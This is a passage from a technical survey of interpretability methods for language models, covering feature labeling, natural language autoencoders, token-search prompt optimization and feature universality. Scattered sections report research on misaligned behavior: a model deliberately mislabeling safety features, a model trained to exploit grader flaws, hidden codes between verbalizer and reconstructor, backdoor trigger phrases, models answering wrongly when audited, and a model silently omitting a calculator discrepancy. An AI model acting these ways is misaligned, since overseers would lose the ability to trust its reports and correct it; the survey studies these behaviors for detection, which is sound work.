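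Baeumel and colleagues object that labels written by GPT-4 make interpretation a black box again, because they depend on a second model's predictions. The score partly answers this objection, since a wrong label should lead to wrong predictions no matter how GPT-4 arrived at it. But the score applies only to the kind of text used in the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label that performs well may fail when the data change, as happened with the interpretations of neuron 221.

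### Optimizing the label instead of the input

In *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, Julian Schulz and Seamus Fallows warn that a misaligned language model might deliberately write poor labels for features that matter to safety. Their method uses gradient descent to search for labels and a language model only to judge them.

The prompt asks Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, whether a certain word in a sentence is an example of a concept. In place of the concept's name, the researchers insert a mixture of tokens with weights pᵢ. Let m be the model's probability of answering yes, and let f be 1 if the feature is active on the word and 0 if it isn't. The optimizer changes the mixture to minimize

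−(1/n) Σ [f log m + (1 − f) log(1 − m)] − λ₁ Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + λ₂ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The first term, an average over n words, is large when the label leads to wrong predictions. The second is the entropy of the mixture, which falls as the weight concentrates on one token. The third discourages tokens that are unlikely at that point in the prompt, based on qᵢ, the probability that Llama gives token i.

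For a feature that is active on animals, the optimizer reached "animal" after about 500 steps, briefly passing through "Anim" and "rabbit". These intermediate tokens may explain why gradients worked better here than in the search for text that activates a BERT neuron. A nearly correct label already predicts many of the activations, so the optimizer can improve it gradually. In the BERT experiments, the neighbors of a word that activated the neuron often did not activate it.

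The method failed on a feature for mammals when the training text contained few other animals. It again produced "animal", because that label was almost never wrong on the words tested. After Schulz and Fallows added more animals that aren't mammals, it produced "mamm". Labels based on top-activating examples can be too broad for the same reason, since those examples rarely include near misses. The method also failed on palindromes, which Llama couldn't recognize even with the right label.

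The method remains a proof of concept. All of these features were synthetic, with activations of 0 or 1 that the researchers assigned to words. The method also takes more computation than asking a language model for a label, because it needs a separate optimization for each one.

### Readable features in untrained networks

Bricken and colleagues found readable features even after shuffling their model's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on a larger scale in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. Automated labels of the features scored about equally well for both.

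A network with random weights still gives each token its own vector, and the later layers don't erase all the differences. A feature that fires only on the token "file" is therefore easy to find, and a label such as "the word 'file'" predicts its activations almost perfectly, even though this structure comes from the text and the tokenizer rather than from training.

The result shows that a high average score isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found what a model learned, but it doesn't show that features of trained models are meaningless. Individual features can provide such evidence. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responds to photographs of the bridge as well as to its name, and nothing in a random network would connect the two. Comparing against a random network is also an easy precaution, much like using random sentence sets in the BERT experiment.

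### Similar examples, different effects

Even a label that correctly describes what activates a feature can be a poor guide to what the feature does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested feature descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote some texts that should activate the feature according to the description and some that shouldn't, and the researchers checked whether the feature was more active on the first group. In the output test, they amplified the feature and asked a judge model to use the description to pick out the resulting text from texts made by amplifying other features. They found that the tokens a feature promotes were a better guide to its effects than the texts that activate it.

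Promoted tokens aren't always enough to show what a feature does either. Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes two features that both fire on the word "green", promote words related to green and have similar top-activating examples. When the researchers asked the model for the color of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

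The second feature was connected to later features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colors on web pages. When the researchers suppressed this feature and asked the model for the hex value of green, it gave the code for blue. The examples had included code about the color green, but a reader could easily have dismissed that code as incidental.

To see whether such connections help in general, the team collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike on a dashboard. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely, and the team scored the position of the correct one as

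(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

Random guessing would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 0.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With top-activating examples alone, the ranking was barely better than guessing. The team had chosen groups of features that looked alike, so the examples would probably be more useful for features picked at random. Still, a researcher who investigates a behavior often finds several similar features. The connections between features, which the Circuits team read from InceptionV1's weights, contain information that the text examples lack.

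### Turning activations directly into text

Some newer methods skip the examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to describe a sparse-autoencoder feature from its direction alone. It inserts the direction into the model's internal vectors at a marked place in a fixed prompt, and the model writes an explanation. The prompt includes no examples of text that activates the feature, so the method could also describe features whose dashboards have none.

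Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispense with the list of features as well. While a dashboard describes one feature over many texts, their method describes a model's whole activation vector at one token of one text. It uses two modified copies of the model. The verbalizer receives the vector h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training minimizes

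‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The description consists of discrete tokens, so the verbalizer can't follow a gradient through it as an ordinary autoencoder would. Instead, the researchers use reinforcement learning: the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes those with smaller errors more likely.

Training that started from unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense descriptions, so the verbalizer was first trained to produce Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. After the full training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

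In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They then scaled the difference between the vectors and added it to the model's activation. The model's new rhyme matched the edit only about half the time, but this is still evidence that the description had captured something the model used.

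Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the method with sparse autoencoders in an auditing exercise. An automated auditor had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The cause was that researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers. With natural language autoencoders, the auditor could identify this without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of exploiting the grader.

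The comparison somewhat favors the new method. Both tools were trained on generic text, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained what that model had learned. The choice of layer also mattered, since the output of a verbalizer trained on a later layer never mentioned the grader's flaws.

### Are the descriptions true?

Unlike a dashboard, which shows real text, a verbalizer can make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the input were common and didn't become rarer with training. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they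 can't check claims about what the model is computing that way.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system that Chalnev had developed independently. The system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the reconstruction worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers also did better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

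In principle, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code in which false statements carry the information needed for reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found such codes consistently in an artificial setting where the correct descriptions were known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for them in their own system by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the text.

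In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal anything a model can't simply report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to name the native language of people who had written essays in English. It generally did better from descriptions of its activations on an essay than from the essay itself. The same was true for bloggers' ages and the periods in which books were written. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so this advantage may be limited to weaker models.

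They also found that better reconstruction can make the descriptions less useful. All their scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or a plausible method for solving a math problem, even as reconstruction improved. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

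The method may have an advantage over a fixed collection of examples because it can show what changed in a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied it to the difference in activations between an original model and a version trained to conceal a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models they tested.

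### What laboratories still use features for

Two of the main laboratories in this field have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behavior and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

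Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, though. In June 2026, members of Anthropic's fellows program called them a valuable tool and presented a new variant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used features to check what their verbalizer wrote. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculator that returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. A separate analysis, based on features for numbers ending in 91 and 92, supported this account. It found that the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own answer.

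## Can a search over tokens do what gradient ascent could not, and at what cost?

A dashboard can show only existing text, and a verbalizer describes an activation without supplying an input that produces it, so a few researchers have kept trying to optimize text. Their newer methods avoid the mixtures of tokens that made gradient ascent fail. Every candidate is a sequence of real tokens, and the methods use the gradient only to find promising tokens to change.

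### Swapping one token at a time

A token-swap search starts from a short prompt, often a string of random tokens, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the feature's activation with respect to the embedding at each position, and use it to estimate the effect of every possible replacement.
2. Choose some of the replacements with the best estimates, and run the model on each changed prompt to measure the real activation.
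3. Keep the best prompt.

If a token has the embedding e and a possible replacement has the embedding e′, the estimated change in the activation f is

(e′ − e) · ∂f/∂e

With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 possible single replacements. One backward pass ranks them all, so the search needs to test only a few hundred.

In a swap search, the gradient only has to get a good token onto the shortlist, because the search then runs the model on each candidate. Take the earlier invented example, in which a neuron's activation is the product of the two numbers in an embedding. Suppose the current token is p = (1, 0), where the gradient is (0, 1). The estimated gain is 1 for token q = (0, 1) and 0.4 for token s = (0.3, 0.4), so q ranks higher. But when the search runs the model on both, q gives an activation of 0 and s gives 0.12. The search therefore keeps s,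 the best of the three tokens, which gradient ascent on mixtures missed.

The best-known token search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which comes from research on adversarial prompts. The prompts it produces are usually gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words.

### Adding a penalty for gibberish

Thompson and colleagues extended GCG in 2024 to make the results readable. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximizes

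L(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ H(m(t₁…tᵢ), tᵢ₊₁)

Here t is a prompt of n tokens and f(t) is the activation. H is the cross-entropy of each token, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model m assigns to it given the preceding tokens. The second term is λ times the prompt's average cross-entropy, which is lower for more fluent text, so the language model serves as a learned prior.

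The best value of λ varies between features, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10, and keeps one prompt for each. In every round, it makes 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token with one of the 512 tokens that the gradient ranks highest at that position. It then keeps the best of the 256 variants for each value of λ. The search often gets stuck, so every 30 rounds EPO keeps only one of the eight prompts and continues from it.

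After 300 rounds, the researcher has a series of prompts that range from fluent ones with moderate activations to gibberish with high activations. These are three of the prompts for neuron 2 in layer 12 of Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights:

| Prompt | Activation | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| KESTON has not escaped entirely un | 4.61 | 4.05 |
| TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un | 6.00 | 6.46 |
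| WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 6.78 | 9.59 |

For comparison, 12-token passages from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. All three prompts contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un", presumably the start of "unscathed". Prompts from the same run descend from one another and can inherit words, so the overlap alone doesn't show that these words matter to the neuron.

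To check which tokens matter, Thompson and colleagues replaced each one with 32 alternatives and recorded how far the activation fell. For an early-layer neuron, only tokens near the end of the prompt had much effect, while a neuron in layer 17 also depended on earlier words. A list of dataset examples doesn't include this kind of small experiment on the input.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues most closely studied neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, which responds to phrases that introduce examples, such as "for example", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo". The optimizer also found the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "i.e. for example", which the researchers say activates the neuron more strongly than either phrase alone. They suspect that the neuron detects several such phrases and responds more when more than one is present. Few people would write "i.e. for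 example", so a dataset search could easily miss this effect.

The published prompts support that explanation only in part. Ordinary phrases in fairly fluent prompts produced activations of up to 7.3, and odd combinations reached 8.9. But one of the two strongest prompts, with an activation of 10.1, ends in the ordinary phrase "so for example" after a string of nonsense, which must have contributed something. Measuring the effect of combining phrases would require changing only the phrase in a given prompt.

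The search was also unreliable. Over 60 runs from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Below about 5, this neuron responds to many unrelated things, so someone who ran the search once and got a weak result might never learn that the neuron is related to examples. They also couldn't tell from that result whether the search had failed or the neuron had no stronger trigger.

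Thompson and colleagues compared the optimized prompts with the 64 most activating passages in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is typical of real text, the optimized prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher. At higher cross-entropies, their activations far exceeded any in the dataset.

This advantage on natural-looking text didn't extend to random directions. For 50 random directions at each of seven layers, the researchers looked for prompts that maximized the activation along each direction. EPO did best when any prompt was allowed. When its prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the average for real text, scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile did slightly better. Much of optimization's gain on such directions therefore comes from using prompts that don't resemble natural text. But a random direction may not represent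 anything in the model, so the result may not hold for real features.

### From neurons to sparse-autoencoder features

Thompson and colleagues expected polysemantic neurons to remain hard to interpret even with optimized prompts, and suggested optimizing prompts for sparse-autoencoder features instead. Other researchers did this later in 2024, and Cardoso and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as moderately interpretable.

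Graham and colleagues then built ContextBench to compare methods on the same tasks. It includes 205 features from two language models, chosen to vary in how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. The detailed results cover the 102 features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

If an important word consists of two tokens, swapping in either one alone usually makes the text worse, so a search that changes one token at a time never reaches the word. Two variants of EPO are meant to fix this. EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and adds its rewritten versions to the search. EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, along with some random ones, and has a second language model fill in the rest, which it can do using the words on both sides of a gap.

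Graham and colleagues compared only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Within this range, ordinary EPO produced a higher activation than the top dataset examples for 95% of features, and EPO-Inpainting did so for 97%. GPT-4o without optimization did so for only 17%, although it was given the feature's label and top examples.

In two cases, the optimized prompts also corrected a first impression of what a feature responds to. The top dataset examples for one feature were mostly about recent celebrities, but the optimizer got higher activations with famous people from the past. The feature seems to respond to fame, and the recency was probably a quirk of the dataset. Another feature had a misleading automatic label on Neuronpedia, and the prompts GPT-4o wrote using that label activated the feature only weakly. The optimized prompts showed that the feature mostly responds to the number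 "1".

Swapping tokens one by one works badly when a phrase has no effect until several tokens are in place, because a partly correct phrase scores no better than a wrong one. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a secret phrase, then used EPO to search for prompts that made wrong answers more likely. EPO found one-token phrases in 5.1% of attempts and never found a phrase of two or three tokens.

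Optimizing for a better target helped a great deal. Another of their models gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it, and EPO failed to find such prompts when it optimized for the probability of wrong answers. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to recognize these prompts from the model's activations and optimized prompts for the classifier's direction. The new prompts produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. But training the classifier required examples of the kind of prompt they were trying to find.

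### ADAPT and its rivals

Cardoso and colleagues found that the starting prompt strongly affects how well GCG does, so their method, ADAPT, first searches for good starting prompts. It begins with thousands of single tokens, extends them with tokens to which the language model gives high probability, and keeps the prompts that activate the feature most. In the second stage, half of the rounds swap tokens using gradient rankings, and the other half use replacements to which the model gives high probability. ADAPT keeps its prompts in three groups that mostly don't compete with each other, so that minor variations of one prompt can't crowd out the rest.

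ADAPT's developers tested it on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST on 84.0%. BEAST only extends prompts with likely tokens and uses no gradients. GCG did better than BEAST in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. This may be why ADAPT, which combines the two approaches, did well throughout. The developers used default settings for the other methods, so more careful tuning might narrow the gap.

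In this test, GCG also beat EPO on 63.2% of the features, while in ContextBench EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. The two studies compared the methods differently. Graham and colleagues excluded prompts outside their fluency range, which removed most of GCG's. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations, and in their test GCG optimized six prompts independently, while EPO optimized more and less fluent versions of similar prompts. GCG is therefore a reasonable choice when the goal is high activation alone, and EPO when the text should also be readable.

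### How much does the gradient help?

To test how well the gradient ranks replacement tokens, Cardoso and colleagues took prompts from earlier GCG runs for 50 features. They drew replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and recorded which ones raised the activation. The improvements were spread almost evenly across the ranks, whereas an accurate ranking would have put most of them near the top. The top ranks did contain more of the largest improvements, so the gradient still helped, but mainly by occasionally ranking a very good token highly.

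They then tried tokens to which the language model assigned high probability, without using the gradient. Many of these, particularly punctuation and formatting tokens, raised the activation even though the gradient had ranked them low. This fits the BERT experiments, where the gradient also missed strongly activating words.

The result therefore depends heavily on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the top dataset example's activation. Starting from model-written text gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. The method so requires running the search several times, as Thompson and colleagues did with the "example" neuron, which multiplies the compute needed.

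### Do prompts need to be fluent?

The argument for fluency in 2024 was that gibberish is hard to interpret, and that readable text makes up such a tiny part of all possible prompts that an optimizer is unlikely to produce it unless the search favors it. Graham and colleagues add that fluent prompts are more likely to occur in real use and to reveal patterns that generalize.

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty makes optimized prompts easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged prompts that three methods (GCG, GCG with a penalty of λ = 1, and ADAPT) produced for 60 features. The raters knew what each feature was supposed to detect and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the prompt showed it. Adding the penalty to GCG did not noticeably change the ratings. Prompts with higher activations got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.645 for plain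 GCG. Nearly all the prompts that activated a feature more strongly than its top dataset example were interpretable, even without a penalty.

The researchers also thought a penalty might keep the search from getting stuck among strange prompts. They tried values of λ from 0.3 to 9, and the higher values made the activations worse.

These results are evidence against the idea that fluency is essential, but they are not conclusive, because the penalty may have been too weak to make the prompts more fluent for many of the features. The penalty is subtracted from the activation, so its relative strength depends on how large the feature's activations are. With λ = 1, lowering the cross-entropy from 12 to 5 raises the objective as much as 7 more units of activation would. That is a large gain for a neuron that peaks at 10 but a very small one for a feature that can reach 200. Features in the later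 layers of Gemma 2 2B have much larger activations than those in early layers, and most of the features in the rating experiment came from the last three of the six layers tested.

The raters preferred ADAPT's prompts to the other two kinds. ADAPT builds its first prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability and adds a fluency penalty in later rounds, so the higher ratings may come from stronger activations, more natural text or both. Since the raters already knew what each feature detects, the experiment shows that they could recognize the pattern in a prompt, but not that they could have discovered it there.

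Studying what a feature does in ordinary use requires fluent prompts, because a strange prompt may activate the feature in a way that real text never does. Fluency matters less for finding which word activates the feature, since a reader can pick that word out of gibberish.

### Training a model to write the prompts

A recent alternative to running a separate search for each feature is to train a model to write text that activates a given feature. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, as natural language autoencoders do, to train a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 27 billion weights. The copy receives a direction, inserted into its internal vectors, and writes a text. The original model then reads the text, and the reward is the highest cosine similarity between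 the direction and the original model's activations over the last 16 tokens.

They tested this model on activation vectors from documents that they had kept out of its training. The goal was to find a text that produces a similar vector:

| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| GCG | 0.39 |
| EPO | 0.40 |
| Best match in 10 million tokens of existing text | 0.57 |
| Trained model, one text | 0.76 |
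| Trained model, best of 64 texts | 0.85 |

EPO and GCG took 280 and 82 times as much computing time per vector as writing the 64 texts, so the researchers ran them on only 64 of the 486 vectors. Both did worse than a simple dataset search. The task differs from ContextBench's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Here a prompt had to match all 5,120 numbers in a vector, whereas a prompt that activates a feature needs to score highly along only one direction.

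With eight attempts for each of 512 sparse-autoencoder features, the trained model activated 89% of them and exceeded the highest activation in 10 million tokens of existing text for about 30%. It failed to activate 6.5% even with 64 attempts. Features that depend on position were especially difficult. The model failed on 29% of those for lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of features for topics.

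De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested whether the generated texts help to explain a feature. A language model wrote one description from them and another from dataset examples, and a judge used each description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. The judge recognized 71% of the activating passages with descriptions based on dataset examples but only 38% with those based on generated texts, although it made fewer false alarms with the latter. The descriptions based on generated texts were too narrow, probably because the texts for a feature resembled one another. Choosing more varied texts didn't close the gap.

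Photographs had a similar advantage over optimized pictures in the two-photograph task. The same objection applies here, because the new passages came from the same kind of source as the dataset examples. But the result shows that text can activate a feature very strongly and still give a poor idea of the feature's usual range.

### The cost of one feature and of all of them

A single ADAPT run takes about 80 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). The public collection of autoencoders that Cardoso and colleagues used has 16,384 features for each of the model's 26 layers, or 425,984 in total. Optimizing one prompt for each would take

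425,984 × 80 seconds ≈ 34 million seconds ≈ 394 days

on one GPU. Other methods aren't much faster. An EPO run on Pythia-12B takes about 200 seconds, and the ContextBench settings, with three starting prompts and 150 rounds of about one second each, come to roughly eight minutes per feature.

A dataset search runs the model only once on each passage, and all the features share that computation. Doubling the number of features adds some arithmetic in the autoencoders but doesn't require running the model again. This is a strong practical reason why dashboards contain dataset examples.

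For one feature, the comparison reverses. With the settings that Thompson and colleagues used, an EPO run tests 256 prompts of 12 tokens in each of 300 rounds, so the model reads about 920,000 tokens. Dividing the size of a corpus by this number gives the number of runs that would require the same amount of reading:

| Text to search | Equivalent number of EPO runs |
|---|---|
| 3.1 million tokens (the Neuronpedia dashboards described earlier) | 3 |
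| 10 million tokens | 11 |
| 100 million tokens | 109 |
| 500 million tokens | 543 |

This is only a rough guide. It leaves out the extra compute for the backward passes that optimization needs to get gradients, and it assumes that a token takes the same compute to process in a short prompt as in a long passage. It also assumes that one run is enough. The 60 runs on the "example" neuron processed about 55 million tokens, more than half of a 100-million-token search. So for one feature or a handful, optimization takes less compute than a new search of a large corpus. If someone has already published a dashboard for the feature, looking at it requires no new computation.

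Training a model to write text that activates a given direction takes a lot of compute. It uses 8 million examples, followed by 300 rounds in which the model writes about 16,000 texts per round. After that, each new direction takes little compute. The method therefore suits someone who expects to examine many directions in the same model, but examining a different model would require new training.

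A verbalizer like the one in a natural language autoencoder can give a first impression of a single feature with less compute than a search over tokens. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* describes giving the verbalizer a feature's direction and getting back a fairly coherent explanation, although it had probably never received such a direction in training. But the explanation can be wrong, and it is harder to check than an optimized prompt, which anyone can test by running the model on it and measuring the activation.

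### Where optimization still pays

Optimized text is most useful when a corpus is unlikely to contain the right examples, most simply when the trigger is rare. A misspelling such as "exmaple" may be too uncommon, or activate the neuron too weakly, to appear among the neuron's top dataset examples, but an optimizer can still produce it. This works only if parts of the trigger already have some effect, which is why the search failed to find two-token passwords.

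Unusual inputs can also help test an idea about how a feature works. If a neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, it should respond strongly to combinations that nobody would write. The optimizer produced some candidates for the "example" neuron, which a researcher could follow up with controlled prompts. The work on InceptionV1 used drawn curves in a similar way, but here the optimizer generates the inputs.

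A third use is to separate things that usually occur together. Cardoso and colleagues give the example of a concept that appears in the corpus mainly in one language, so a reader of the top examples can't tell whether the feature represents the concept or the language. An optimizer can vary one without the other. This worked for the famous-people feature, but nobody has measured how often it works.

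Optimization can also look for text that activates two features together, which may never happen in a corpus. Cardoso and colleagues combine the two activations a and b into one score:

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

This score is higher when the two activations are balanced. For activations that sum to 10, it is 5,120 if both are 5, about 3,260 if they are 9 and 1, and only 10 if they are 10 and 0. For a feature that responds to the Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, the optimizer produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", which refers to both magnets and the Marvel character Tony Stark. The method fails for some pairs, for instance when each feature responds only to its own particular token.

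Finally, researchers often want to understand a direction that isn't in any public collection, such as a steering vector, which they add to a model's activations to change its behavior. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made steering vectors for 334 known concepts and had a language model pick each concept from ten options after reading eight texts. It was right 95.8% of the time with texts generated by their trained model and 61.4% of the time with the best matches from 10 million tokens of existing text. This result supports generating text for new directions, but the test didn't include EPO or GCG, so it doesn't show that a token-swap search would do as well.

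## Which claims of the Circuits thread held up in language models?

Generating text for a direction is worthwhile only if the model uses that direction to represent something. Olah and colleagues claimed in 2020 that the features of image networks are directions, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The claim about directions has held up well in language models, with some changes. The claim about reading circuits from weights has held up least well.

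### Features as directions

Steering provides the most direct support for the claim that features are directions. Adding a multiple of one feature's vector, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature's, to a model's activations changes the output in the way the feature's text examples suggest. Bricken and colleagues also observed that a feature's activation seems to correspond to how intensely or clearly its property is present, which we would expect if the activation measures a distance along a direction.

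It is less clear which directions are the features, because a larger autoencoder can divide one feature into several. Bricken and colleagues found this in a one-layer language model and call it feature splitting. Their autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing files as strings of letters and digits. The autoencoder with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

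One of the three base64 features responds mainly to letters and another to digits. This division reflects the tokenizer, which merges neighboring digits into one token, so another digit can't come right after a single-digit token. The third feature seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Splitting can therefore reveal distinctions that the model really makes.

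It can also produce features that are too narrow. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, and the features became less general as their total number grew. Specific features can also take over cases from a general one, leaving features such as "US cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

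Splitting may come from the autoencoder or from the model. Suppose a vector is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "the" and one for "physics". Representing it with two features requires a total activation of 2, while a single feature for "the" in physics texts requires only √2 ≈ 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favors the narrow feature. But the narrow feature may also be useful in the model's computation. Separate features would add their effects, promoting every word that often follows "the" and every physics word, while a combined feature can promote just the nouns that follow "the" in physics. Bricken and colleagues believe this second explanation is at least partly right. They also think there may be no correct number of features.

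Some properties may need more than one dimension. The days of the week are a natural example, because they form a cycle. A model could place them around a circle, giving day k, with k from 0 to 6, the coordinates

r · (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

where r is how strongly the day is present. In a July 2024 note from Anthropic, prompted by work by Engels and colleagues on multidimensional features, Olah suggests a way to tell such a circle from seven separate features. If the model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous representation. An autoencoder could describe the circle with seven features, or with seventy, and never arrive at a final list. Bricken and colleagues suggest that shapes like this may be why splitting continues.

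Olah concedes in his note that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* conflated the idea that each feature has a single dimension with the idea that a model combines features by adding their vectors and expresses intensity by scaling them. He considers the second idea much more important, because most interpretability methods would still work if only that one were true. On the circle, for example, Tuesday still has its own direction, which a classifier can detect and a researcher can add to the model's activations.

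Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find features that are rarely active, but some of their features are dense, firing on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training produces these by accident. They removed the directions of dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. Removing the same number of ordinary features didn't have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the model.

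Many of these features form pairs that point in opposite directions. An autoencoder's activations can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent both directions along a line. Some features track the position in a sentence or paragraph, which is always relevant to predicting the next token. Others promote or suppress tokens that start with a certain letter. Of the 100 tokens that one such feature affects most, 98 start with R.

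Other dense features may not have a fixed meaning. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from a search for a buyer, and in another it seemed to distinguish healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with this pair and asked a judge model which member of the pair the new text resembled. The judge model rated 4% of cases unclear when its comparison examples came from the same text, and 71% when they came from other texts. The pair may track whichever topic is current. A dashboard would show its examples from many unrelated texts, so a reader would probably find no common theme. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the pair has a general meaning that is hard to recognize.

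### Do different models learn the same features?

Even when trained on the same model, two autoencoders can learn different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if any feature there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but many recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between.

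Removing the stable features damaged reconstruction and prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features still lie in roughly the same part of the activation space in every run, so they aren't pure noise. The autoencoders apparently divide this region differently each time, as you could cut a circle into seven parts starting from any point.

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models on the same data from different random starting points, and an autoencoder for each. They matched each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations on the same text were most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The Arabic-script feature had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.91. Bricken and colleagues call this the most minimal version of universality, since the models had the same design and training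 data. Some of the similarity may also come from the text itself, because even networks with random weights have features for single tokens.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied a stricter test to neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another model, ρ, and the highest correlation with any of a set of random mixtures of that model's neurons, ρ′. They then averaged the difference over the other four models:

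excess correlation = average of (ρ − ρ′)

The subtraction matters because a neuron that matches a random mixture equally well is no evidence that individual neurons correspond. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2, a little over 1%, scored above 0.5, compared with about 4% in the small version.

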